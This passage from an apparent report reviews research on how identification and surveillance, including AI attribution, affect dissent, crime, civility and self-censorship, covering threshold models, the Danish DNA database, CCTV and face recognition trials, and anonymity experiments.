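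Abuse also silences people, which gives supporters of identification a free speech argument of their own. Citron and Penney (2019), in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, say that women and marginalized groups withdraw from online life when harassed. The legal scholar Helen Norton makes a similar point about targets who fear for their physical safety, in a 2025 article whose abstract LexBlog published. In Becker's terms, suppose posting a comment is worth 5 to a woman, but she faces a 20 percent chance of abuse that would do her 50 in harm. Her expected harm is 10, so she stays silent. If identification deterred enough abusers to cut that chance to 5 percent, her expected harm would fall to 2.5 and she would speak. But a rule that also revealed her name could increase the harm from abuse, because the remaining abusers could find out where she lives.

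### Silence that spreads

People also watch what others say before deciding whether to speak. In the 1970s the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that most people fear isolation and constantly judge which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think they are in a minority go quiet, which makes their side look smaller than it is and leads more of its members to go quiet. She called this a spiral of silence. Gibson (2025), in *Self-censorship and the ‘spiral of silence’*, applies the idea to the United States, where growing distrust between Republicans and Democrats has made disagreement socially riskier.

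If the spiral of silence works as described, a small increase in traceability could have a large effect. A few nervous critics would stop speaking for fear of being identified, and their silence would lead others who had no such fear to stop too. The majority would then see little disagreement and wrongly conclude that there was none.

People sometimes publicly support what they privately oppose, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. He used it to explain how a government can look secure for decades and then fall within weeks, as happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. In his account, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they join.

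In a hypothetical hospital, ten nurses all privately want the director to resign, but each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak up before she will. The thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first nurse speaks up, but nobody joins her because the others are all waiting for at least two people. Then one of the nurses with a threshold of 2 has a bad week, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins the first nurse, then the other nurse with a threshold of 2 joins, then the nurse with a threshold of 3, and so on until all ten are protesting, although only one nurse's threshold has changed.

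AI attribution would tend to raise these thresholds. If the first nurse's threshold went from 0 to 1, nobody would speak and the hospital would look calm. But the staff would like the director no better, and the director would have lost the only public sign of their discontent. Kuran's theory therefore predicts that surveillance can make public behavior look better for a long time without making an institution any safer. The theory can't predict when a revolt will come, because nobody can observe the thresholds.

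### A formal model of dissent and punishment

In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) turned the deterrence account into a mathematical model that also includes the punisher's decisions. The model has many individuals and one authority, which could be a government, an employer or a platform.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Desired dissent | How much dissent a person would like to express, from 0 to 1 |
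| a | Expressed dissent | How much they do express, from 0 to δ |
| β | Boldness | How much they value acting as they wish |
| τ | Tolerance | The most dissent that the authority leaves unpunished |
| ν | Surveillance | How closely the authority watches, from 0 to 1 |
| ψ | Severity | How heavy the punishment is |

The authority notices dissent of strength a with probability ν + (1 − ν)a, so stronger dissent is more likely to be noticed. The individual's payoff is β(1 − δ + a) minus any punishment, so each extra unit of dissent she expresses adds β before punishment.

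People whose desired dissent is within the authority's tolerance say what they like. What the others do depends on the form of punishment. Under uniform punishment, everyone caught over the limit pays the same penalty, ψ. A person's best choice is then either to cut back to τ or to say everything she wants to. She speaks freely if

β(δ − τ) > ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ)

In this model, a nurse defies the authority when she gains more from doing so than the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If her desired dissent is 0.6, her boldness is 2, the tolerance is 0.2 and the severity is 1, defiance gains her 0.8. With surveillance at 0.1, her expected punishment is 0.64, so she speaks. If surveillance rises to 0.8, her expected punishment rises to 0.92 and she cuts her dissent back to the permitted 0.2, although the rules and the penalty haven't changed.

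Her more radical colleagues may keep criticizing the hospital. Among people as bold as she is, the higher level of surveillance silences those whose desired dissent is between 0.45 and 0.67, but those above 0.67 still defy the hospital. An employer that fires people for any criticism may therefore silence moderate critics but not the most radical ones.

Under proportional punishment, the penalty is ψ(a − τ), so it grows with the offense. The pattern then reverses if surveillance is imperfect. Mild critics speak freely because they risk little, and stronger critics tone down what they say. With the same boldness and tolerance and a severity of 3, nobody would go beyond 0.41 when surveillance is 0.1. That ceiling falls to 0.27 when surveillance is 0.5, and at 0.8 everyone stays within the permitted 0.2. If surveillance is perfect, people defy the authority when their boldness at least matches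 the severity, and otherwise they obey it completely.

In Daymude and colleagues' model, an authority wants as little dissent as possible but also wants to avoid punishing people. They prove that its best policy is always to tolerate no dissent, detect all of it and threaten a penalty severe enough to deter even the boldest person. If people believe the threat, nobody dissents and the authority never has to punish anyone. A hospital may therefore have never fired a critic either because it tolerates criticism or because its staff are too afraid to criticize it.

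In the model, surveillance costs the authority nothing. This assumption would have been unrealistic when watching people required many informants, but it is becoming more reasonable as AI lowers the cost. The model also assumes that the authority never punishes the wrong person, which is harder to defend.

### When dissent collapses and when it lasts

A real authority doesn't know how bold its people are and may be unable to impose such a harsh policy immediately. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that learns by trial and error. It starts with a randomly chosen moderate policy. In each round, which represents days or weeks, it slightly changes its tolerance, surveillance or severity, and keeps the change unless it leaves the authority worse off overall.

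In one simulation run with 100,000 individuals, the authority began with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it. Cracking down would have meant punishing most of the population, so it became more tolerant instead, and by about round 250 it allowed everything. It then reversed course, because when nobody is breaking the rules, an authority can threaten harsher penalties without having to punish anyone. It cut tolerance in small steps at first, so the strongest dissidents had to give up only a little to comply, and most of them did. By the time the cuts were large, surveillance and severity were too high for them to resume their dissent. Punishments rose briefly around round 750, as the authority dealt with the boldest dissidents, and by round 5,000 dissent had almost disappeared. Even if each round lasted only a day, 5,000 rounds would take more than 13 years.

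When average boldness was high and average desired dissent was moderate, however, the authority almost never found a suppressive policy within 10,000 rounds and tolerated nearly everything. Under proportional punishment, the dividing line between suppression and tolerance was an average boldness of about 1.2. Increasing boldness also lengthened the period of open dissent more than proportionally. In Nautilus' *When Do People Speak Out Against Tyranny*, Forrest says that early willingness to speak out and suffer for it has "an outsized effect" on how long suppression takes.

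These results depend on treating boldness as a fixed trait, while in Noelle-Neumann's and Kuran's theories, people's willingness to speak depends on how many others are speaking. In a preliminary attempt to include social influence, Daymude and colleagues let each person's boldness drift toward the average of their neighbors'. Because most people start out cautious, the bold ones almost always became more cautious, and no revolt occurred. A revolt can occur in Kuran's threshold model because one extra speaker may be enough to prompt the next person to speak.

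According to Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows*, the researchers have no data to test the model because nobody can know what people would have said without an authority. They offer examples instead, such as Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted posts and accounts after a harsh national security law. These examples fit the model, but nearly every theory in this section would also predict less posting after such a law. The model is more useful for showing what follows from its assumptions. Under those assumptions, more surveillance does not suppress speech if the authority tolerates all dissent, and punishing all dissent equally silences moderates first.

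### Whether progress needs room for disapproved conduct

All these theories take people's views about what deserves punishment as given, but those views change. Schneier and Penney argue in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that AI surveillance could stop those views from changing. They expect systems that notice every small offense, such as littering or jaywalking, link it to an official record and fine the offender on the spot.

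Schneier and Penney's main examples are same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana. Many people once considered both immoral, and the law forbade them. Over several decades, people came to see them as acceptable, and legalization followed. They say this required a counterculture that could experiment and eventually show everyone else that morality could change. To the extent that surveillance prevents such experiments, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

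One objection is that people acting under their own names won many reforms. In 1971, 343 French women signed a published statement that they had had abortions, which was then a crime, and France legalized abortion in 1975. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the US government fired in 1957 for being gay, fought the dismissal openly and became a leader of the gay rights movement. Openness was part of how such campaigns worked, because people who learned that a friend or colleague was gay often changed their minds. An anonymous pamphlet could hardly have had the same effect.

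But these cases also support a weaker version of Schneier and Penney's argument, because the movements needed both some people who would give their names and many others who could not safely do so. The French women had their abortions in secret and went public later, together, when prosecuting them would have been awkward. If a system had caught each woman at the time, the state could have punished her alone. Many members of the gay rights group that Kameny cofounded in Washington used pseudonyms. The civil rights movement had famous leaders, but in 1958 its largest organization, the NAACP, went to the Supreme Court to keep its Alabama membership list from the state, because members whose names came out had lost jobs and received threats.

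Successful reformers are also a biased sample, since history seldom records the people who were too frightened to begin. The Supreme Court, however, once held by five votes to four that people challenging a government policy had obviously not been chilled, because they had identified themselves by suing (Askin, 2009, *Chilling Effect*). On that reasoning, almost nobody could prove a chilling effect, because the people it silenced would not be in court.

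"Impossible" is therefore too strong, since some people will accept almost any penalty and some authorities choose not to enforce their own laws. Near-perfect enforcement would more likely make such reforms slower and rarer, and leave them to the unusually brave. But the privacy that protected gay couples also protected men who beat their wives, and exposing that violence was progress too. Schneier and Penney offer no way to tell in advance which forbidden conduct later generations will accept. They could reply that nobody else can either, and that this is a reason not to enforce every rule perfectly.

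## Field studies of deterrence and cooperation

Crime is the best place to look for evidence that identification improves behavior, because most people agree there should be less burglary and assault, and courts keep records of both. The strongest study involves DNA, which can link a person to a crime scene much as AI attribution links a writer to a post.

### The Danish DNA database

Until 2005, Danish police could store DNA profiles only from people suspected of a few serious crimes, such as murder and rape, and only if an investigation needed them. A new law then let them take a sample from anyone charged with an offense with a maximum sentence of at least 18 months, including burglary and simple assault. The share of charged people who were added to the database rose from 4 percent in May 2005 to almost 40 percent in October.

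Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used this jump as a natural experiment. They compared men aged 18 to 30 whom police charged in the two years before the change with those charged in the two years after, a total of 38,674 men. They left out the summer of 2005, when police were still adapting.

Registration cut a man's chance of a new conviction within a year by 6.5 percentage points, a 42 percent fall from the usual rate of about 15 percent. This estimate applies to men who entered the database because of the reform. Convictions fell by only about 2.3 points among all the charged men, but the reform had raised registration by 35 points, so the effect on the men it added is 2.3 divided by 0.35, or roughly 6.5 points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 10 points. When the researchers repeated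 the analysis as if the reform had happened in other years, they found no effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

A DNA database also helps police catch people, so registered men could be convicted more often even if they committed fewer crimes. Anker and colleagues separated this effect from deterrence by looking at how soon charges followed crimes. A laboratory needs about four weeks to process a sample, so a database match can't explain a charge within three weeks of the crime. Convictions that began with these quick charges fell by 43 percent in the first year, which suggests that the men were committing fewer crimes.

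The researchers could then estimate how strongly crime responds to the chance of getting caught. Police normally solved about 40 percent of these crimes. Over three years, registration raised that by about 5 percentage points, or 12 percent of the usual rate, while the registered men committed an estimated 32 percent fewer crimes. Dividing 32 by 12 gives 2.7, so a 1 percent rise in the chance of getting caught cut crime by about 2.7 percent. To get this figure, the researchers assumed that registration deters quickly solved and slowly solved crimes equally. If the two effects differed by a fifth, the figure would be 2.4 or 2.9.

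Registration seems to have helped some of the men as well. The younger ones spent more time in education, and those aged 24 to 30 worked about four months more over the next four years.

Two features of the study limit what it can show about AI. The men knew they were in the database because an officer had taken their DNA, and Anker and colleagues stress that deterrence depends on the risk people think they face. An AI system would not deter people who had never heard of it, however accurate it was. The men had also all faced criminal charges, and the researchers say their results do not apply to the whole population.

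### Why certainty deters more than severity

In the simplest version of Becker's expected-cost model, doubling the chance of a penalty deters people as much as doubling its size. In practice, the chance of a penalty usually seems to matter more than its size, probably for several reasons.

One reason a higher chance of getting caught can deter crime more than a longer sentence is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose a young man gives each year only 70 percent of the weight he gives the year before. A ten-year prison sentence then feels to him like 3.24 years, and a twenty-year sentence like 3.33. Doubling the sentence makes it feel only 3 percent worse, but doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected punishment.

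People who are caught also suffer harms that no judge imposes, such as shame or the loss of a job. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, *s* the sentence and *k* these other harms, the expected harm is *p*(*s* + *k*). With *p* at 0.1, *s* at 10 and *k* at 30, the expected harm is 4. Doubling the sentence raises it to 5, while doubling the chance of getting caught raises it to 8. Becker gave a further reason, which Anker and colleagues quote: people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of a penalty than to its size.

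The Danish reform did not change criminal sentences, so the study can't directly compare the effects of certainty and severity. But it shows that a fairly small increase in certainty can have a large effect. The *k* in the formula also matters for speech, since the nurse who criticizes her hospital could suffer from being identified even if nobody formally punishes her.

### Ordinary cameras

Cameras have a much weaker record. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, combined 40 years of evaluations and found a modest fall in crime. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* reports results from 76 studies, most of them in Britain and the United States. Crime fell by 13 percent overall compared with places without cameras, but the effect varied greatly.

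| Place or type of crime | Studies | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 8 | −37% |
| Residential areas | 16 | −12% |
| Town and city centers | 33 | No significant change |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | −14% |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant change |
| Disorder | 6 | No significant change |

Only 6 of the 50 studies that checked found signs that crime had moved to nearby areas. Cameras reduced crime only when someone watched the footage live (by 15 percent) or when authorities combined them with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing (by 34 percent).

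*Expansion of Police Surveillance Technology* (Piza, 2026) reports that only 6 of 12 newer camera evaluations found a significant fall in crime, and 4 of those 6 combined cameras with measures such as police patrols or better lighting. In the two studies that combined cameras only with another device (a license-plate reader or a gunshot detector), crime did not fall significantly.

License-plate readers are the closest of these older technologies to AI attribution, because they automatically identify every passing car and check it against police databases. In good field experiments, patrols with plate readers deterred no more crime than ordinary patrols. The readers don't seem to help detectives much either. One large police agency documented using them in 5 to 7 percent of eligible investigations, and they helped solve about a fifth of those, or roughly one eligible case in a hundred.

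The most encouraging results for Ellison come from American real-time crime centers, where staff use camera feeds, plate readers and other data to direct officers. Piza cites research in Chicago that linked the opening of such centers to falls of about 3 to 17 percent in ten kinds of serious crime. These centers are the closest thing to Ellison's plan that researchers have evaluated. However, the evidence comes from only a few cities, and because the centers also send officers to the scene, surveillance alone may not explain the falls. Piza concludes that surveillance technology probably played little part in the recent fall in American homicides.

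### Cameras that recognize faces

An ordinary camera may record a thief nobody can identify. Face recognition might therefore bring the deterrent effect of cameras closer to that of DNA databases, but so far police have mostly counted arrests, which don't measure deterrence.

The most detailed recent figures come from Croydon in south London. For six months from October 2025, police compared the faces of people on the high street with a list of people they were looking for. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier.

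The fall in crime is weak evidence of deterrence because the police did not compare Croydon with a similar area that had no face recognition. They chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, and unusually high crime often falls back toward its normal level anyway. The cameras also ran only when officers were there to make arrests, so the officers may have deterred people more than the software did.

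At the headline rate of one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests take about 101 hours, so the cameras were on for only a little over 2 percent of the six months. They could still have deterred crime the rest of the time if people didn't know when they were off. Removing 173 wanted people from the streets may also have reduced crime without making anyone else behave better.

Other trials provide little evidence about deterrence. In Perth, Australia, the police commissioner called visible deterrence a major benefit of a trial that led to 79 arrests, according to 6PR's *Police hail deterrence as real success of AI facial recognition trial* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from face recognition. These arrest totals don't show whether either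 trial deterred people.

Essex Police in England commissioned tests of its live facial recognition system from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that, in the Cambridge test, the system correctly identified about half of the people on a watchlist and very rarely misidentified anyone. It was significantly more likely to recognize Black participants correctly. The laboratory's test found no significant difference at the stricter settings, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says the force is confident it can now use the system fairly. If the Cambridge result is right, a Black offender was more likely to be caught than a white offender who had done the same thing.

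The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) says a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect on crime during or after the use of face recognition. The group opposes the technology, so its one-line summary deserves some caution. But the evidence that face recognition deters crime is currently limited to before-and-after figures and officers' impressions.

### Cameras on the police

Ellison also predicted that constant recording would improve police conduct. David Yokum and colleagues tested part of this in Washington, D.C., where the police department randomly chose which officers would wear body cameras. They detected no difference between officers with and without cameras in the use of force or in complaints from the public.

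This result seriously weakens the case that recording alone improves behavior, since the trial was large and random assignment made the groups comparable. The trial could still have missed an effect. Officers without cameras often work beside officers who have them, so the cameras may have influenced both groups. Bystanders had also been filming police with their phones long before the trial.

Ellison could reply that supervisors have no time to watch most body-camera footage, and that the Washington trial did not test constant checking by AI. His reply has some support, since results from ordinary cameras show that they work better when someone is watching. But an alert to the chief of police would change little if the chief did nothing, and AI can't make the chief act.

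### Good conduct in front of neighbors

Identification can also encourage people to do good. In 2013 Erez Yoeli and colleagues published an experiment with an electricity company whose customers could volunteer for a program to prevent blackouts. The company posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of residential buildings. Residents signed up with their name and apartment number on some sheets, and with only a code that neighbors couldn't recognize on others. Far more people volunteered when their neighbors could see who had signed up, and making sign-ups visible in this way worked better than offering money.

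Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer tested a harsher form of exposure before a 2006 primary election in Michigan and published the results in 2008. One group of households received a letter about the duty to vote, and a second was told that researchers were studying whether they voted. Households in a third group were shown their own past voting records. Those in the last group also saw their neighbors' records and were warned that everyone would receive an updated list after the election. Turnout rose with each increase in exposure and was highest in the group whose neighbors would find out whether they had voted.

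These experiments involved a different kind of identification from the Danish database. DNA registration raises traceability, because police can link a man to a crime, but his neighbors learn nothing. The sign-up sheets and letters raised connectedness, and they changed what people did even though the only penalty anyone faced was a neighbor's opinion.

### Attackers who can hide behind others

Deterrence works only if identification leads to the right person and someone can punish them. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau (2011) examine proposals to redesign the internet so that every piece of data carries a mark, like a license plate, identifying its sender. They argue that this would not stop sophisticated attackers.

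Such attackers often break into one computer, use it to break into a second, and attack their real target from there. A license plate on the data would identify the owner of the last computer, who may know nothing about the attack. Tracing the attack further back may require help from several countries, some of which may refuse. Criminals can also steal someone's login details and leave a trail that leads to that person.

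Identification may achieve little even when it succeeds. Clark and Landau point out that spammers must reveal something about themselves to collect payment. Spammers are safe because they live in distant countries or because the law is unclear, not because they are anonymous. Foreign intelligence services have even less to fear from being identified.

Universal identification would mainly harm people who don't try to evade it. Some medical websites, for example, avoid collecting visitors' identities so that people will ask frank questions, and universal identification would undermine that. AI attribution could affect public discussion in a similarly uneven way. A professional propagandist can rent accounts and have a model rewrite every post, so a nurse who writes about her ward in her own words would be easier to identify.

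### What carries over to speech

People respond to a higher chance of being identified if they know about it and expect consequences. This probably applies to speech as well as crime, since nothing in the Danish results suggests that the effect depends on the act being harmful.

The size of the effect can't be applied to anonymous commenters. The estimate of 2.7 comes from young men who started with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. An anonymous commenter might have started with a 0.1 percent chance, and AI might raise it to 1 percent, an increase of 900 percent. Multiplying that by 2.7 would give a fall of 2,430 percent, which is impossible.

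It is also much harder to say whether a change in how people express their opinions is an improvement. The law defines burglary, courts decide who committed it, and almost everyone agrees that less of it is better. There are no such rules for opinions. A camera that recognizes faces can identify a demonstrator as easily as a thief, but people disagree about whether fewer demonstrators would be a good thing.

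The Michigan letters revealed whether people had voted, which is public information in the United States, but not how they had voted, which is secret. Most people think voting is good, so the pressure from neighbors encouraged something few would object to. If the letters had revealed which candidate each household chose, the same pressure would probably have pushed people toward whichever candidate was popular on their street.

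Abuse has features of both crime and the expression of opinion. Threats of violence are illegal almost everywhere, so the evidence from crime is most relevant to them, provided that police act on what they learn. The effect on ordinary insults is harder to predict. Insults often come from a moment's anger, as violence and disorder do, and cameras did not significantly reduce either. However, DNA registration did reduce convictions for violent crime, and *Surveillance cameras and crime*, a review of randomized and natural experiments, found that cameras may reduce unruly behavior in football stadiums. A stadium can ban fans caught on camera, but an online forum would need a penalty that abusers can't escape by opening another account to get the same effect.

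## Controlled experiments on anonymity and surveillance

Someone who types an insult to a stranger usually doesn't know the stranger's name, can't see them and makes no eye contact. Any of these conditions could explain the insult, but a real-name rule changes only the first. The three nearly always occur together outside a laboratory, so researchers have to design experiments that separate them.

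### Anonymity and eye contact

In *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*, Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) randomly paired 142 students from two Israeli institutions. Each pair discussed a dilemma by online chat and had to agree on a solution. According to Scientific American, the partners sat in different rooms, and some had to share identifying details, some could see a side view of their partner's body through a webcam, and some had to keep almost constant eye contact through close-up cameras on top of their computers. Each of these three conditions could be on or off, which gave eight combinations. The researchers measured hostility from the students' own reports, experts' ratings of the transcripts and an analysis of the wording.

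Lack of eye contact was the only one of the three factors with a statistically significant effect of its own, though the researchers had expected it to have the weakest effect and anonymity the strongest. Anonymity made a difference only when combined with lack of eye contact. According to Scientific American, participants were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden, and even anonymous students rarely made threats if they had to keep eye contact.

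If this is right, real-name rules address only a minor cause of abuse. But the experiment had only 142 students in 71 pairs, about nine pairs for each of the eight combinations, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of anonymity. The students also had no prior quarrel with each other.

The researchers presumably knew who all the students were, so every student was traceable. The experiment changed only what the partners knew about each other, which is closer to connectedness than to traceability. The same is true of most laboratory work on anonymity, which can show how people treat someone who knows their name but not how they behave when the police or an employer could find them.

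Earlier results were mixed. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite one experiment in which anonymous people sent more hostile messages than people talking face to face, and another in which people whose names or addresses were disclosed were more hostile than anonymous ones. The first comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity, because people talking face to face also see each other.

They also cite evidence that the same cues affect honesty. In some studies, people talked longer about intimate matters when the interviewer was out of the room, and were less willing to answer sensitive questions in an online survey that showed the surveyor's photograph. Another study, on subjects such as shoplifting, found no difference between a questionnaire and a video call. If the first results hold, making people more visible to each other would discourage some personal disclosures as well as some insults,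 as Suler's theory predicts.

### Which norms anonymous people follow

In 1969 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo told female students to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Those in hoods and loose coats gave longer shocks than those wearing normal clothes and name tags, which seemed to confirm that people lose their restraint when nobody can recognize them. But when Zimbardo repeated the experiment with soldiers, the identifiable ones gave longer shocks. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, compare this with a 1979 experiment in which people dressed as nurses gave fewer shocks than people dressed in Ku Klux Klan robes. The participants in that experiment seem to have taken cues from their costumes about how to behave.

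A well-known Halloween study fits Zuckerberg's claim better. According to PsyPost, the first child to approach a table of candy and money was more likely to steal if anonymous or in a group. Most of the other children then copied the first, whether or not that child had stolen, so anonymity affected them at least partly through the first child's example. The first few comments in an online discussion might have a similar influence, so a site could get some of the benefit of identification by moderating them carefully.

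*Deindividuation and antinormative behavior* (Postmes and Spears, 1998) combined the results of 60 experiments, most of them offline, and found that "deindividuated" people, such as those in masks or crowds, tended to follow the norms of the particular situation. This supports SIDE, the theory that anonymous people identify more strongly with their group, over the older view that they lose control.

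Huang and Li did the same for online experiments. They found 13 articles, published between 1990 and 2013, with a combined sample of 2,042. The average correlation between anonymity and conformity to group norms was small, at 0.16, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.24. If half of all participants conformed, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 58 percent of anonymous participants and 42 percent of the others did.

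| Experiments in which | Average correlation | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Partners' pictures were hidden or shown | 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Partners sat in separate rooms or the same room | 0.05 | −0.19 to 0.29 |
| Partners withheld or exchanged personal details | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |
| Participants knew of a second group | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Participants knew of no other group | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |

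Hiding people's faces had a clear effect, while withholding personal details had almost none. The second result is weak evidence that names matter little, because the details in those experiments were things like hobbies and favorite films. Participants could exchange them without saying who they were, and nobody could have used them to find a person's home or employer.

The individual correlations behind this average also varied widely, from −0.41, where anonymous people conformed much less, to 0.76, where they conformed much more. Chance accounts for only about a quarter of this variation, so anonymity probably has different effects in different groups. Huang and Li included only published articles in English. Since journals tend to prefer positive results, the true average may be lower than 0.16.

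Conformity can make a forum more or less civil, depending on its norms, so these experiments give more reason to focus on those norms than on whether members use their real names.

### Political arguments without names

Most of these studies had little to do with politics, where people have stronger reasons to be rude. Lecheler, Jaidka and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Anonymity*, built a social media platform and had people use it to discuss gun rights in the United States. They separately varied whether participants were personally anonymous and whether they could see signs of each other's political allegiance. On Twitter, for instance, someone can hide their name but put a party slogan in their profile.

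*Behind Anonymity* (National University of Singapore, 2022) found no support for the claim that personal anonymity makes discussion less civil or lowers its quality. People who hid their names but showed their politics had the best discussions, which were more rational and less abusive. The paper's explanation, which is close to the social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE), is that people who represent a group in public feel more pressure to behave as its members should.

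The researchers also suggest that incivility may have dropped because anonymous participants were less motivated to think about what others wrote, and so engaged less and insulted each other less. That would be another form of people going quiet, this time caused by anonymity. This possibility is one reason to measure more than insults. Another is that rational comments in this experiment were only slightly less likely than other comments to be uncivil, so removing every insult from a platform would not necessarily lead to better arguments.

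*Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (Combs, Tierney and colleagues, 2023) examined how an anonymous discussion affected the people who took part. The researchers recruited Republicans and Democrats in early 2020 and offered some of them money to test a chat app. The invitation didn't mention politics. The 1,201 people who downloaded the app received a gender-neutral pseudonym and a partner from the other party, with whom they discussed immigration or gun control for up to a week. They had to send 14 thoughtful replies and were not supposed to give their names. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject.

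A few days later, everyone completed a survey that appeared to be about health but repeated earlier questions about politics. The people who had chatted had become 0.22 standard deviations less polarized than the essay writers, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.41. This means the average chat participant moved further toward moderation than about 59 percent of the essay writers. The estimate applies to people who completed at least ten exchanges.

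| Group | Reduction in polarization, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Partner correctly labeled as from the other party | 0.25 | Yes |
| Partner wrongly labeled as from the same party | 0.26 | Yes |
| Partner's party not shown | 0.15 | No |
| Republicans | 0.38 | Yes |
| Democrats | 0.09 | No |

The differences between these groups could easily be due to chance. Still, of the three label groups, people who didn't know their partner's party showed the smallest effect. Combs and colleagues suggest that a good conversation changes people's view of the other side more when they know which side they are talking to. Like the gun rights experiment, this suggests that showing some facts about a speaker while hiding their identity may help.

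Participants whose partners wrote more civilly also became less polarized, but the researchers did not assign civility at random, so civility may not have caused the change. People with milder opinions, for example, might both get politer replies and change their minds more easily.

Combs and colleagues' experiment shows that strangers from opposing parties can argue about guns or immigration under invented names and come away less polarized overall. The clearest change was in their opinions on the subject they discussed. Their feelings toward the other party also seemed to improve, but that change could be due to chance. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports a similar effect from online discussions in Britain, although it was weaker when the partners disagreed. Everyone who chatted in Combs and colleagues' experiment was anonymous, so they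 can't say whether the same people would have done better or worse under their real names. The app they used also differed from an ordinary comment section in ways that probably helped, since people talked one to one, earned money for thoughtful replies and could report an abusive partner.

### A prompt before posting

Twitter tested a way to reduce abuse that did not involve users' names, in a randomized trial published by Matthew Katsaros and colleagues in 2022. Software checked tweets for offensive language before they were sent. When it found some, users in one group saw a prompt inviting them to reconsider, while users in the other group saw no prompt.

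The prompted users posted fewer offensive tweets. Some deleted or rewrote their drafts, and prompted users also wrote fewer offensive tweets later. The reduction was modest, and a prompt is unlikely to stop someone determined to harass a particular person. But these were real users on a real platform, and none of them had to disclose any identifying information.

This trial is a useful benchmark for real-name rules. If some online abuse comes from people who would reconsider after a few seconds, a site can prevent that abuse without exposing its other users. Supporters of identification would then need to show that it prevents enough additional abuse to outweigh its harms. They might well be able to show this for threats and organized harassment, which a brief pause does not prevent.

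### Reminders of government surveillance

In the experiments so far, the audience was another participant or the other users of a platform. A 2016 study by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff tested a more powerful observer. In an online survey in January 2015, 255 American adults saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State. They rated how likely they would be to comment on it, share it, like it or write their own post on the subject. Before this, 121 of them read a reminder that the National Security Agency monitors what citizens do online and that the researchers could not prevent it.

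The reminder had no significant effect overall, or among people who thought most Americans disagreed with them about the airstrikes. Stoycheff found an effect only when she also considered whether people thought the surveillance was justified. Among those who did, the reminder made people who thought they were in the minority less willing to speak.

That result is surprising, because one might expect surveillance to silence the people who distrust it. Perhaps those people had already decided what they were prepared to say online, or were determined not to let the government stop them. But the finding is fragile, because it depends on a combination of three factors in a sample of 255, so few people were in the relevant group. Stoycheff also showed the reminder before asking whether surveillance was justified, so the reminder may have changed some of the answers.

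News coverage was less cautious. According to an Atlantic article quoted on Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, knowing that the government might be watching leads many internet users to censor opinions outside the mainstream. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured what people said they would do about a fictional post. People may never follow through on a stated intention to comment, or may comment in anger after saying they wouldn't.

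### Public and private answers on campus

The economist Luca Braghieri had a better way to detect the effect of an audience. He compared what people said in public with what similar people said in private. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) describes his experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which had a planned sample of about 300. The students rated their agreement with 15 statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Ten statements were on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and offensive Halloween costumes, and five were on subjects that other students had considered uncontroversial.

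Braghieri promised half of the students complete anonymity. He told the others that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that they did not need to give their names because the laboratory already had them. He never shared the names, but the message gave students a reason to worry that he might.

On the sensitive statements, students in the second group moved 0.24 standard deviations toward the opinions most acceptable on campus. This was about half a point on the scale, or a quarter of the usual difference between liberal students and the rest. Their answers to the five uncontroversial statements hardly changed, which suggests the warning affected opinions they thought others might judge.

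Liberal students changed their answers much less than moderates and conservatives, whose private opinions were further from what the campus accepted. As a result, the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public, and public statements made the students seem to agree much more than they did.

Fear of what others would think also made the students in Braghieri's experiment sound less tolerant. They were asked whether students may disrupt a controversial speaker's lecture and prevent it from going ahead. About 30 percent of the private group found this acceptable, and the share was around 10 percentage points higher in the public group. Answers that contained the words "freedom of speech" were five times more likely to come from the private group. This makes it hard to accept the reply Mill might have given, that the public answers were better because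 the students had considered whether they could defend them.

The experiment measured preference falsification but not silence, because each student had a slider to move for every statement. In a real discussion, many of those who shifted their answers would probably have said nothing instead.

### What listeners lose

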